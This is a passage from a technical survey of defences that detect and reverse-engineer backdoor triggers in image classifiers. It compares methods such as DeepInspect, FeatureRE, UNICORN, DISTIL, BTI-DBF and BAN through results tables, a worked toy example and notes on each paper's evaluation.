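Hu and colleagues also dropped the loop over target labels. Their loss pushes an image out of its correct class without specifying where it should go. A single run may therefore find the wrong label, so they run the search several times, with another term that favours triggers that differ from the earlier ones. A separate classifier then judges the model from the shape, colour and effects of the recovered triggers. Training that classifier requires a stock of models known to be clean or backdoored, which Neural Cleanse doesn't need. Reese and colleagues report that accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of models used for training.

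### Working with few clean images or none

All the methods so far need clean images, which a developer may lack. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) uses the model to create substitutes. For each class, it adjusts an artificial image until the model assigns the image to that class with high confidence, a process called model inversion. It then trains a generator, a small network that takes random noise and a target label and outputs a trigger for that label. The generator's loss rewards triggers that send the substitute images to the target label and penalises those above a certain size. The generator learns all labels together, so DeepInspect does not search for each one separately. Finally, it applies an outlier test much like Neural Cleanse's, with the same constant (1.4826) and threshold (2).

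DeepInspect flagged all five of the backdoored networks in its main test and none of the clean ones. It was 5.3 times faster than Neural Cleanse on a network with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times faster on networks with 2,622, but somewhat slower on those with 10 and 43, where training a generator takes more time than it saves. Chen and colleagues also report that it detected triggers that Neural Cleanse missed, but they ran Neural Cleanse on the substitute images, which it was not designed for. With real clean images, the two performed about equally well. DeepInspect's advantage is therefore mainly for developers who have no data. The test also included only five backdoored networks, with small squares and watermarks as triggers, so it is weak evidence that substitute images would be good enough for other models.

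A developer who has even one real image may not need substitutes. However, almost any network, clean or backdoored, has some faint pattern that changes its prediction for that image and no other, and the usual search finds this pattern before it finds the trigger. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) addresses this problem with a method called SmoothInv, which makes 40 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's predictions. The random noise disrupts fragile patterns, but a planted trigger tends to survive because the model has learned to recognise it strongly. SmoothInv then follows the gradients of the averaged prediction towards a candidate label. It sets a fixed limit on the total change instead of using a mask and a size penalty.

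They compared methods on four backdoored networks, giving each method one image and the correct target label. The figures are the recovered triggers' average success rates, in per cent:

| Method | Polygon | 30 × 30 square | 9-pixel pattern | Single pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Topological prior | 28.4 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Tao and colleagues' pixel method | 10.8 | 24.0 | 30.8 | 43.2 |
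| SmoothInv without the smoothing | 36.0 | 54.0 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| SmoothInv | 88.0 | 88.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

The fourth row shows that the search did better than all three older methods even without added noise, so part of the gain comes from dropping the mask and the size penalty. Smoothing made the most difference for the two larger triggers. SmoothInv's figures are somewhat inflated because Sun and Kolter kept the best result from eight settings for each image.

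SmoothInv can recover a trigger from one image, but detecting a backdoor with it takes more images. The method allows the same total change for every label, so the size of a recovered trigger cannot be used to identify the target. The check is instead whether the pattern also works on other clean images. In the four networks, only the pattern for the true target label did. Sun and Kolter left a full test of detection for later work.

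### Triggers that are not small

Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that triggers are small by enlarging the white square on traffic signs. Once it grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the target label's mask was as large as those of the clean labels and the anomaly index fell below 2. The limit depends on how hard it is to flip images to the clean labels. Neural Cleanse could still detect triggers covering 39% of the picture in the YouTube Face network, which recognises 1,283 people, but it failed above 18% in the network that recognises ten digits. The limit also depends on the method, since Chen and colleagues report that DeepInspect still detected a 16 by 16 square on traffic signs.

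A large trigger need not be conspicuous. If the Blended attack's faint overlay has an α of 0.1 at all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, its mask size is 102, in the middle of the sizes for the clean labels in the worked example. This size is still an upper limit on δ for the target label, but it is too high to guarantee that the label stands out. The search may still find a smaller pattern that works, as it did in the Trojan Attack networks. Shen and colleagues excluded large triggers and Instagram-style colour filters from the threats K-Arm is meant to handle.

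No single mask and pattern can reproduce WaNet's warp on every image, so there is no |T| to set a limit. On all four WaNet networks that Tao and colleagues downloaded, Neural Cleanse stayed below its threshold and their pixel method exceeded it. They attribute this to training on warped pictures, which had made the networks sensitive to simple features such as curly lines that a small pattern can presumably imitate. Such a pattern is enough to flag the model, but the developer can learn very little about the warp from it.

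## Recovering triggers that are not patches

The formula x′ = (1 − α) ⊙ x + α ⊙ t leaves out some filters as well as warps. A filter that raises contrast by turning each pixel value x into 1.1x − 13 would need an α of −0.1, which the formula does not allow. The formula does cover a filter that darkens every pixel by 10%, with α at 0.1 everywhere and a black pattern, but the mask is then as large as that of a faint Blended overlay.

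*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines a trigger more broadly, as a function π from images to images, which covers patches, filters and warps. But the paper notes that for warps such as WaNet's, there is not always a distance within which the change counts as small. Without some limit, a defender's search could again paste an airplane over every picture.

### Activations that all triggered images share

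Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, place the limit in feature space. Their method, FeatureRE, starts from the fact that a trigger works whatever else is in the picture. Suppose the feature extractor S_a outputs 1,000 activations and the trigger sets 50 of them to particular values. If those 50 values are enough to make the final classifier S_b output the target label, the other 950 can be anything. The set of all such activation arrays is

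H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}

Here a is an array of activations, the mask m selects the 50 entries, and t contains the trigger's values for those entries. Wang and colleagues call H a hyperplane by analogy with three-dimensional space, where fixing one coordinate leaves a plane.

To check the idea, the researchers backdoored ResNet-18 networks with six attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack, and identified the 3% of neurons that mattered most to each backdoor. Those neurons were active to a similar degree for most triggered images, but not for clean ones. The researchers chose the neurons using the real triggers, which a defender doesn't have, so FeatureRE has to find m by optimisation.

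It searches for m together with a function F that alters images. F is a U-Net, a type of network that takes in an image and outputs another of the same size. For a candidate label y, the search minimises

ℓ(y, S_b((1 − m) ⊙ S_a(x) + m ⊙ t))

over clean images x, where t is the average of the selected activations over the altered images F(x). In other words, the program runs a clean picture through the early layers, overwrites a few activations with values typical of altered pictures, and checks whether the remaining layers output y. There are three constraints:

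1. F(x) must stay close to x, with a mean squared difference of at most 0.15 after the usual rescaling of pixel values. On CIFAR-10 this allows a typical change of about 20 brightness levels out of 255.
2. The selected activations must be nearly the same for all altered images, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25.
3. The mask may cover at most 5% of the activations.

The third constraint stops the search from overwriting all the activations with those of an airplane. FeatureRE includes F because activations, unlike pixels, have no natural range, and a search over activations alone could settle on values that no picture produces. It updates F and m in turn for up to 400 rounds, then flags the model if overwriting the activations makes it classify more than 80% of the images as y.

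Wang and colleagues gave each method ten clean images per class. The table shows how many of 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks each one found.

| Attack | ABS | DeepInspect | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Instagram filter | 13 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| WaNet | 11 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Input-aware (IAD) | 3 | 4 | 2 | 19 |

FeatureRE wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean networks as backdoored. Across these tests and two more on digits and traffic signs, it classified 93% of models correctly, compared with about 70% for K-Arm and DeepInspect.

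Reversing the sign of every activation the mask selects can also disable the backdoor. Over five combinations of dataset and attack, this cut the average ASR from 96.76% to 0.26%, and benign accuracy never fell by as much as one point. The mask must be large enough for this to work. When it covered only 1% of the activations, WaNet's ASR was still 57.75%.

This approach depends on the trigger's activations having their effect independently of the network's other activations, a property that Wang and colleagues call orthogonality. When they trained the network to break this property, as an attacker might, FeatureRE's accuracy dropped from 98% to 65%, not far above guessing. The attack also reduced the network's benign accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36%, and they argue that an attacker cannot avoid such a loss. A developer would notice that drop in a CIFAR-10 network, but may not know what accuracy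 to expect from a model built for an unusual task.

A different doubt comes from *InstantForget* (2026), which found that the directions in which triggers move a network's activations align closely with those the classifier uses to recognise the target class. This held for every family of trigger tested. Suppressing the trigger's direction can therefore also damage the recognition of real members of that class. This is consistent with FeatureRE's premise, since a trigger can override everything else in a picture by imitating the target class. The damage did not appear in FeatureRE's WaNet test on CIFAR-10, where benign accuracy fell by 0.05 points. Even if the target class accounted for the whole loss, its own accuracy fell by only half a point.

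The same measurements help explain why FeatureRE works best late in the network. In an early block, the effect of a BadNets patch is concentrated in one area, while Blended and WaNet change activations almost everywhere. By the last block, all three effects are spread out, so the shape of the trigger in the image matters much less. FeatureRE's average accuracy was 86.5% when Wang and colleagues split the network at the ninth convolutional layer and 94.75% when they split it at the last.

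### A mask in a space other than pixels

FeatureRE's F is a network that produces the right activations, and it gives no general account of what a trigger is. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, supply one by keeping the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but letting them apply somewhere other than in pixels. In their definition, a trigger is a mask m and a pattern t such that, for some transformation φ with an inverse φ⁻¹, the poisoned image is

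x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t)

The transformation φ converts the image into another representation, the mask and pattern change part of it, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, this is the old formula for patches. Faint, regular stripes, for example, alter every pixel, but they change only a few entries in the image's Fourier transform, which represents the image as a sum of waves. A trigger that covers many pixels can therefore be small in a suitable representation, where limiting the mask size becomes useful again.

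Wang and colleagues sort known attacks by the space in which they operate. Patches and Blended belong to pixel space, Instagram filters to signal space, WaNet to feature space, and BppAttack, which rounds colour values, to numerical space. The defender doesn't know which of these the attacker used, so UNICORN learns the transformation too. Two U-Nets, P and Q, stand in for φ and φ⁻¹. For each label y, the search adjusts P, Q, m and t to minimise ℓ(y, f(x′)), where x′ = Q((1 − m) ⊙ P(x) + m ⊙ t), under four constraints:

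1. Q must undo P, so that ‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ is below 0.01.
2. The mask may cover at most 10% of the new space.
3. The poisoned image must look like the original, with a score above 0.85 on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images.
4. The activations that the trigger compromises must determine the output whatever the other activations are.

For the fourth, UNICORN learns another mask, m′, over at most 10% of the activations at the last convolutional layer. It combines the activations inside m′ from a poisoned image with all the others from an unrelated clean image. S_b must still output y with a loss below 0.5, which means a probability above about 61%. Wang and colleagues tested a network with a patch backdoor by replacing the other activations with those from 100 random clean images, and the planted trigger still worked 95.32% of the time.

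UNICORN was tested on networks of nine designs, trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and backdoored with eight attacks: a patch, Blended, sine-wave stripes, three Instagram filters, WaNet and BppAttack. The triggers it recovered succeeded on 95.60% of unseen images on average. On ResNet-18, Neural Cleanse recovered triggers with success rates of about 90% for the three pixel-space attacks, but only 56% to 74% for the others.

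Those rates come from networks that all had a backdoor, so they do not measure how well UNICORN separates backdoored models from clean ones. In a smaller detection test, UNICORN flagged a model if a recovered trigger worked more than 90% of the time. It found 19 of 20 networks with patch triggers, all 20 with filter triggers and 18 of 20 with WaNet triggers, and falsely flagged one of 20 clean networks. Neural Cleanse found 19, 2 and 8 of the backdoored networks, respectively.

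The learned transformation and the constraint on activations are both necessary. Without the constraint, the average success rate on one network design fell from 94.25% to 64.56%, because the search found general distortions unrelated to the backdoor. Adding the constraint to Neural Cleanse without the transformation raised its detection accuracy on filters from 52.5% to only 55.0%.

UNICORN can also examine a feature extractor that has no classifier attached, which is useful to a developer who downloads one to build on. It looks for a trigger that makes any picture's features resemble those of a reference picture from the target class. Wang and colleagues tried this for three classes and trained new classifiers on top of the extractor. The recovered triggers fooled the new classifiers 97.01% of the time, compared with 97.87% for the planted triggers.

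### Keeping adversarial noise out of the search

A U-Net is flexible enough to produce adversarial perturbations, which are slight changes that fool a network whether or not it has a backdoor. If the search returns one of these, a clean model will appear to have a backdoor. To avoid this, *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The generator learned from millions of real images, so its outputs tend to have coherent shapes and colours, which adversarial noise usually lacks.

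For a source class s and a target y, the method works as follows:

1. It draws an image of pure noise.
2. At each of 50 steps, the diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner image. The gradient of log(f(y|x) / f(s|x)), computed on the classifier under test, shifts the proposal towards y and away from s. DISTIL also adds fresh random noise at every step to disrupt fragile patterns, much as SmoothInv does.
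3. If the classifier assigns the finished image to y with high confidence, such as 95%, the image becomes the candidate trigger. Otherwise the process starts again, up to five times.
4. DISTIL adds the candidate to other images of class s and subtracts the average probability of s from that of y. The highest result over all pairs of classes is the model's score.

The score is based on the assumption that a planted trigger transfers to new images much better than a chance weakness does. Mirzaei and colleagues call the method data-free, but only generating the trigger requires no data, and the last step needs some clean images from each source class.

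On BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, DISTIL averaged 88.5% accuracy over 11 attacks and three datasets. In round 11 of TrojAI, where models had up to 130 classes and some triggers worked only in a certain place or colour, DISTIL scored 80.4% and K-Arm 61.7%. K-Arm assumes that the trigger is a small patch, which gives it an advantage when that is true. It did better than DISTIL in rounds 0, 1 and 3, with 90.0% against 82.9% in round 1, where every trigger was a polygon of a single colour.

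Most of DISTIL's gain comes from the diffusion model. When Mirzaei and colleagues ran the search directly on pixels, with the help of clean images, the round 11 score was 57.4%. With the diffusion model and the same help, it was 83.9%. Leaving out the random noise lowered the score by only 3.5 points.

Mirzaei and colleagues reported 65.3% accuracy for UNICORN on CIFAR-10 models backdoored with WaNet, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 92.5% in the original UNICORN paper. Mirzaei and colleagues tested more kinds of network, including vision transformers, which may account for part of the gap. Neither figure comes from a neutral source, since Wang and colleagues developed UNICORN and Mirzaei and colleagues were promoting a competing method.

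### Searching a list of known trigger types

Unlike DISTIL, DeBackdoor, from Popovic and colleagues, makes assumptions about what the trigger looks like, but it needs neither gradients nor the model's weights. The defender supplies a few clean images and a list of trigger templates, such as patch, blend, filter and warp. The method then searches for template settings that produce a high attack success rate.

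ASR is a poor guide for this search because it changes only when a prediction changes. If a trigger raises the target's probability from 10% to 30% but another class still has 60%, the trigger has improved and the ASR stays the same. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed version. For each image, it subtracts the highest probability of any other class from the target's probability and passes the difference through an S-shaped curve. It then averages the results over the images, so each small improvement raises the score.

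The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the smoothed score improves. Early on, it also keeps many changes that make the score worse, which helps it escape local optima, but it keeps fewer of these as it continues. DeBackdoor repeats the search for every target label.

A good template greatly reduces the number of values to search. A grid of random numbers determines WaNet's warp, so with a 4 by 4 grid the search covers 32 numbers, compared with 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Inspecting one label took about 18 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network. DeBackdoor achieved an AUC of 1.00 for WaNet on all three datasets tested. On CIFAR-10, the average smoothed score was 99.9% for backdoored models and 28.8% for clean ones.

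The search used the same warp formula as the attack, and grid sizes from the WaNet paper, so these results show how well the method works when its template matches the attack. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software and acknowledge that it may miss a new type of attack until someone adds a template. It does catch some unfamiliar attacks. For example, the ordinary patch template detected an attack that generates patches with varying patterns and positions.

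### When every image has its own trigger

The input-aware attack, in which a generator g makes a pattern for each image, is a harder test for these definitions. Nguyen and Tran train the classifier to give an image the target label when it carries its own pattern, and the correct label when it is clean or carries a pattern made for another image. They also add a penalty, ‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖, which grows when g makes similar patterns for different images. Here x and x′ are two different images.

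The attack fits the definition of a trigger as a function, since a fixed generator produces every pattern. It also fits FeatureRE's premise that the patterns have to agree only in the last layers, because the classifier must turn them all into the same decision, however varied they are. F can also produce a different pattern for each image. This explains how FeatureRE found 19 of the 20 input-aware networks. Wang and colleagues also tested FeatureRE on ISSBA, which hides different, invisible noise in each image, and it found four of five backdoored ImageNet networks.

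UNICORN's definition fits input-aware attacks less well, because m and t are the same for every image. The learned transformation would have to map images into a space where all the generator's patterns coincide, and the two U-Nets are not guaranteed to find one. None of the eight attacks in UNICORN's own evaluation was input-aware. When Mirzaei and colleagues included the input-aware attack in their tests on CIFAR-10, UNICORN classified 73.1% of the models correctly and Neural Cleanse 58.1%.

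DISTIL scored 93.2% in the same test, which is surprising because it adds one fixed image to every picture of a class. Popovic and colleagues offer an explanation from their work on LIRA, another attack that generates separate noise for each image. They found that networks trained on such triggers also learn, as a by-product, to respond to some fixed patterns. The input-aware attack trains the classifier to ignore mismatched patterns from its own generator, but a defender's search can find patterns that the generator would never produce.

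Such by-products can be weaker than the planted trigger. For LIRA on CIFAR-10, DeBackdoor's best fixed patterns had an average smoothed score of 75.0%, compared with 15.8% for clean models. The two groups' scores did not overlap, so the AUC was 1.00, but the 95% threshold that Popovic and colleagues used for WaNet would have missed some of the backdoored models. Finding a fixed pattern also does not recover the generator, so the developer still does not know the rule the attacker would use.

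### Guessing the form and searching every class

FeatureRE and UNICORN cover many more triggers than a patch search, but both still rely on assumptions about the trigger's form. FeatureRE assumes that the trigger changes pixels only moderately and sets at most 5% of the activations. UNICORN assumes that the trigger covers at most 10% of some learnable space. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) distinguishes early detectors, which presuppose how the attacker inserts the trigger, from newer ones that do not. By that standard, FeatureRE and UNICORN replace the patch assumption with looser ones. According to Reese and colleagues, inversion also struggles when several triggers share a target label or when a trigger is designed to look like ordinary content.

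A defender who assumes the wrong form of trigger can identify the wrong target class. *GARD* (2026) demonstrates this with InverTune, a defence for models that learn to match images with text. InverTune identifies the target label by looking for a local patch, then reconstructs the trigger. When the planted trigger was a patch, it correctly identified "banana" as the target. When a trigger for the same target was spread over the whole image, with an attack success rate of 93.77%, it identified "screen" instead.

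The methods of 2022 and 2023 must also repeat the search for every class. UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse needed about 61 hours on ImageNet in Shen and colleagues' test, so UNICORN would take almost a week for one model if the ratio held there, although K-Arm's scheduling could shorten this. FeatureRE uses that scheduling and still averaged about nine minutes on CIFAR-10 and two and a half hours on an ImageNet subset with 200 classes.

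DISTIL is still slow when a model has many classes. A model with 130 classes has 16,770 pairs of source and target, and a full scan in round 11 took Mirzaei and colleagues an average of 14.4 hours. Their fast version tries only one source per target, the class whose features are least like the target's. This cut the average to 0.2 hours but lowered the round 11 score from 80.4% to 75.6%.

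## Separating out the benign features first

A defender searching for a trigger has no example of it, but does have clean images, which show what the network needs for its ordinary work. BTI-DBF (backdoor trigger inversion via decoupling benign features), by Xu and colleagues, starts from these images. The method first identifies the features that clean predictions depend on and treats all the others as suspect. It then looks for a change to the image that changes the suspect features but not the benign ones. The defender does not have to guess the form of the trigger or search the classes one by one.

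### Finding the features that clean predictions need

BTI-DBF splits the network into the feature extractor S_a and the final classifier S_b, and uses a mask m with one entry between 0 and 1 for each activation. It chooses the mask that minimises the sum of

ℓ(S_b(S_a(x) ⊙ m), y) − ℓ(S_b(S_a(x) ⊙ (1 − m)), y)

over the clean images x and their correct labels y. The first term is the loss when the classifier receives only the selected features, and it is low if they are enough for a correct prediction. The second is the loss when the classifier receives only the remaining features. Because of the minus sign, the search favours masks whose leftover features give wrong predictions.

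A toy network with two classes and three features, s1, s2 and s3, shows how this works. The raw scores (logits) for the classes are A = s1 and B = s2 + 5·s3. The backdoor is in s3, since a trigger that raises s3 to 2 adds 10 to the score for B. The defender has two clean samples, (3, 0, 0.2) from class A and (0, 3, 0.2) from class B, so s3 is slightly active in both. The table compares two masks, with losses summed over both samples.

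| Mask | Loss with selected features | Loss with the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.10 | 1.63 | −1.53 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.15 | 1.39 | −1.24 |

Under the first mask, only s3 is left over, and it favours class B for both samples, which is wrong for one of them. Under the second mask, no features are left over, so both classes score 0 and the classifier gives them equal probability. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, per sample, which gives the total of 1.39. The first mask has the lowest total of the eight masks made of zeros and ones, so the method sets s3 aside.

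The method succeeds here because s3 is nonzero on clean images and its values there are misleading enough to be worse than guessing. If s3 is exactly 0 on clean inputs, the two masks tie at −1.29, since the clean samples contain no information about s3. Its mask entry then stays at its initial value. Xu and colleagues start every entry at 0, which would leave s3 among the suspect features, along with any harmless feature that happens to be inactive on the defender's images.

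If s3 is active only in the class B sample, the result is worse than if it is active in neither sample, because s3 then looks like an ordinary sign of class B. The full mask gets the better score (−1.32 against −0.91), and the method counts the backdoor as benign. This could matter in practice, given the evidence that triggers push activations in much the same direction as the target class's own features. The toy case is only an illustration, since a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 8,192 activations at this point and a backdoor can involve more than one of them.

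### Moving the suspect features

The second step trains a generator G, a U-Net like FeatureRE's F, to alter clean images. With the mask now fixed, the training minimises the sum of

‖(S_a(x) − S_a(G(x))) ⊙ m‖ − ‖(S_a(x) − S_a(G(x))) ⊙ (1 − m)‖

over the clean images, subject to ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ. The first term measures how far the benign features move, and the training keeps it small. The second measures how far the suspect features move, and the training makes it large. The limit τ prevents the generator from replacing the picture altogether. Whenever an altered image exceeds the limit, the next training step works only on bringing it back. Xu and colleagues set τ to 0.3 and found that values from 0.2 to 0.3 worked best.

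In the toy network, a generator can raise s3 from 0.2 to 1.2 and leave s1 and s2 alone. The class A sample then becomes (3, 0, 1.2), which scores 3 for A and 6 for B, so the network labels it B. The class B sample stays in class B, so both altered samples have the same label.

To find the target label, the defender runs the altered images through the network and takes the most frequent prediction. Neither of the two formulas contains a target label, since the first uses only the correct labels of clean images and the second uses no labels. BTI-DBF therefore trains just one mask and one generator for a network with 1,000 classes, while Neural Cleanse runs 1,000 searches.

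### How closely the recovered triggers match

Xu and colleagues compared BTI-DBF with five earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and clean images equal to 5% of the training set. For each attack, they trained ten backdoored networks with different target labels and ran each method five times per network, giving 50 trials per method. They measured how often each method identified the correct target label and how far the recovered triggered images were from the real ones in feature space. They used feature space because different pixel patterns can activate the same backdoor.

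Each cell gives the feature distance, then the percentage of trials with the right target. "Pixel" is Tao and colleagues' method, and "Topological" is Hu and colleagues'.

| Method | BadNets | Blended | LC | WaNet | IAD | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 8.20 / 100 | 6.49 / 100 | 0.09 / 100 | 0.41 / 16 | 0.09 / 18 | 11.75 / 16 |
| Pixel | 71.12 / 100 | 3.24 / 100 | 0.14 / 100 | 0.36 / 16 | 0.10 / 16 | 12.31 / 22 |
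| Topological | 24.51 / 100 | 5.39 / 96 | 0.11 / 94 | 0.31 / 28 | 0.09 / 24 | 12.24 / 18 |
| FeatureRE | 22.52 / 82 | 33.10 / 92 | 0.24 / 88 | 0.85 / 18 | 0.13 / 22 | 11.79 / 16 |
| UNICORN | 18.34 / 100 | 2.19 / 96 | 0.37 / 100 | 0.50 / 86 | 0.09 / 18 | 12.38 / 34 |
| BTI-DBF | 7.81 / 100 | 1.79 / 100 | 0.09 / 100 | 0.15 / 100 | 0.03 / 100 | 6.38 / 98 |

BTI-DBF's advantage is almost entirely on input-specific triggers, shown in the last three columns. A random guess would name the right target 10% of the time, and most of the earlier methods did little better. For fixed triggers, BTI-DBF barely beats Neural Cleanse on BadNets (7.81 against 8.20) and ties with it on LC.

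The earlier methods' low scores should be treated with some caution. FeatureRE detected nearly all the WaNet and input-aware networks in its own authors' tests, yet here it identified the right target in only 18% of WaNet trials and 22% of input-aware trials. Detecting a backdoored network is a different task from identifying its target, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Xu and colleagues ran FeatureRE with its published default settings, which may also have contributed.

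The pattern was similar with more classes. On 43 classes of German traffic signs and on 100 ImageNet classes, BTI-DBF identified the correct target class at least 94% of the time for every attack. No earlier method exceeded 42% on WaNet, IAD or BppAttack. For simple patch triggers in the traffic-sign data, however, all five earlier methods scored 100%, while BTI-DBF scored 94%. On ImageNet, Tao and colleagues' pixel method came closer than BTI-DBF to the real BadNets and Blended triggers.

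Training took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10. That was more than 20 times faster than UNICORN and more than three times faster than the pixel method, the fastest of the other five methods.

To test whether the mask is necessary, Xu and colleagues set it to 0 everywhere. This treated every feature as suspect, so the generator changed features as much as the limit allowed. The share of trials with the right target fell to 68% for BadNets, 58% for LC, 44% for BppAttack, 42% for Blended, 24% for WaNet and 22% for IAD. On Blended, the feature distance improved from 1.79 to 1.53 even though the method missed the target in most trials. A small feature distance is therefore weak evidence that a recovered pattern activates the backdoor. In the table above, several methods likewise have a feature distance of about 0.1 on IAD but find the wrong target most of the time.

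Accuracy also depends on the layer at which the network is split. Splitting at the 11th layer gave the right target in 94% of BadNets trials and all Blended trials, but in only 20% of WaNet trials and 32% of IAD trials. For IAD, the rate was 16% at the 15th layer and reached 100% only at the last convolutional layer. Xu and colleagues suggest that a network needs more layers to memorise complicated triggers.

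### When the mask keeps everything

FeatureRE and UNICORN limit the share of activations that a mask may cover. BTI-DBF has no such limit, which Xu and colleagues count as a strength because the defender does not have to choose a percentage. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; a different Xu) argues that this is the method's main flaw, because without a penalty on mask size, the mask tends to fill with ones and leave almost no activations to treat as suspect.

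The toy case shows why. A full mask leaves the classifier with no features for the second term, so it can only guess, which with ten classes gives a loss of about ln 10, or 2.30. The search can improve on this only by setting aside features that do worse than guessing on clean images. If the backdoor produces no such features, a full mask is close to the best available.

Xu, Liu and colleagues measured this on one CIFAR-10 network per attack, with and without a λ‖m‖₁ penalty in the objective. The largest possible mask size is 8,192.

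| Attack | Mask size, no penalty | Mask size, penalty | Loss with the rest, no penalty | Loss with the rest, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8,054 | 2,259 | 2.17 | 0.26 |
| Blended | 8,118 | 2,085 | 2.22 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 7,703 | 7,401 | 2.39 | 2.34 |
| IAD | 7,895 | 7,899 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| BppAttack | 7,260 | 7,148 | 2.78 | 2.80 |

For BppAttack, the leftover features are clearly worse than guessing, as s3 was in the toy network. For BadNets and Blended, the penalty shrinks the masks from about 98% to about a quarter of the maximum, and the leftover features still classify clean images well, so they must include many ordinary, redundant features as well as any backdoor features. Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude that BTI-DBF relies on "prominent" backdoor features, which WaNet, IAD and BppAttack create but simple patches do not. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter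 Space* (2025) reports prominent features for the same three attacks. The evidence is thinner for IAD, because its loss of 2.25 is about what a nearly empty group of features would give.

Other measurements seem to contradict this. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attacks by how far triggered images lie from clean ones in feature space. The distance was large for patches and blended overlays, while WaNet and BppAttack gave mixed results. The two findings are compatible if a patch backdoor strongly affects triggered images but barely affects clean ones, as if s3 in the toy example were 0 until the trigger appeared. BAN's measurements use only clean images, which are all that a defender has.

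Prominence also depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisoned. Xu, Liu and colleagues trained BadNets networks at several poisoning rates. The leftover features had a loss on clean images of only 0.17 at a rate of 1%, compared with 2.06 at 10% and 4.27 at 50%. The attack already succeeded 98.69% of the time at 1%, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden gains little by poisoning more.

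### Adding noise to the weights

BAN combines the penalised mask with a second source of evidence, the network's reaction to changes in its own weights. It has three steps:

1. For each neuron, the program multiplies the weights and the bias by factors close to 1, differing from it by up to 0.3 on CIFAR-10. It chooses these factors by gradient ascent to make the network as wrong as possible on clean images.
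2. It finds a mask with BTI-DBF's objective plus the size penalty.
3. It runs clean images through the altered network, passes only the suspect features to the final classifier, and flags the model if the predictions pile up on one label.

The first step works because altering the weights of a clean network causes errors spread over many classes, while in a backdoored network the most damaging changes tend to activate the shortcut to the target label. The results of this step alone varied a lot from run to run, so Xu, Liu and colleagues added the mask.

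BAN gives the developer a verdict and a target label, but no trigger pattern to inspect or use for unlearning, so the paper instead repairs flagged models by fine-tuning them with the weight noise. BAN is a detector that takes one step from an inversion method, although the paper describes it as an improvement to trigger inversion.

The table shows how many of 20 ResNet-18 networks each method flagged on CIFAR-10. BAN used clean images that the networks had not been trained on, equal in number to 1% of the training set.

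| Networks | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BadNets | 20 | 14 | 18 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Blended | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| WaNet | 11 | 15 | 20 | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| IAD | 0 | 15 | 11 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| BppAttack | 0 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

On these networks, most of the improvement came from the penalty. The original BTI-DBF flagged 51 of the 100 backdoored networks, the version with the penalty flagged 96, and BAN flagged 98. The noise made more difference on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121. There, BTI-DBF with the penalty flagged 164 of 200 backdoored networks and wrongly flagged nine of 40 clean ones, while BAN flagged 192 backdoored networks and no clean ones.

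Neural Cleanse, the oldest method in the table, found every patch and blended overlay, and did better than FeatureRE and UNICORN on these simple triggers. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that newer methods miss weak features because their constraints favour strong ones. They also had to change the settings of both FeatureRE and UNICORN, because FeatureRE's defaults failed even on BadNets and UNICORN's flagged every model, including the clean ones.

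The original BTI-DBF looks far worse here than in its own paper, where it identified the correct target label in every Blended and WaNet trial. Part of the difference is that identifying the target only requires picking the most frequent label, while flagging a model also requires a rule for when that label is frequent enough. The attacks also differed, with a blend ratio of 0.2 here and 0.1 in the original tests. Still, *REFINE* (2025) provides some independent support for the criticism. In its tests, BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 well, but the trigger it recovered for a Blended attack was very different from the planted one.

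The penalty's weight, λ, has to be chosen precisely. In one CIFAR-10 example, the mask size was 7,898 at λ = 0.7, 597 at 0.8 and 22 at 0.9. BAN uses 0.75. A developer can find the narrow useful range by watching the mask size, without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, but would probably have to repeat the search for each new kind of model.

BAN took 56 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF. On 200 ImageNet classes, BAN took about 19 minutes and BTI-DBF about 97. Even without a search over classes, larger images and networks take longer to process.

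### Weaker backdoors and correct labels

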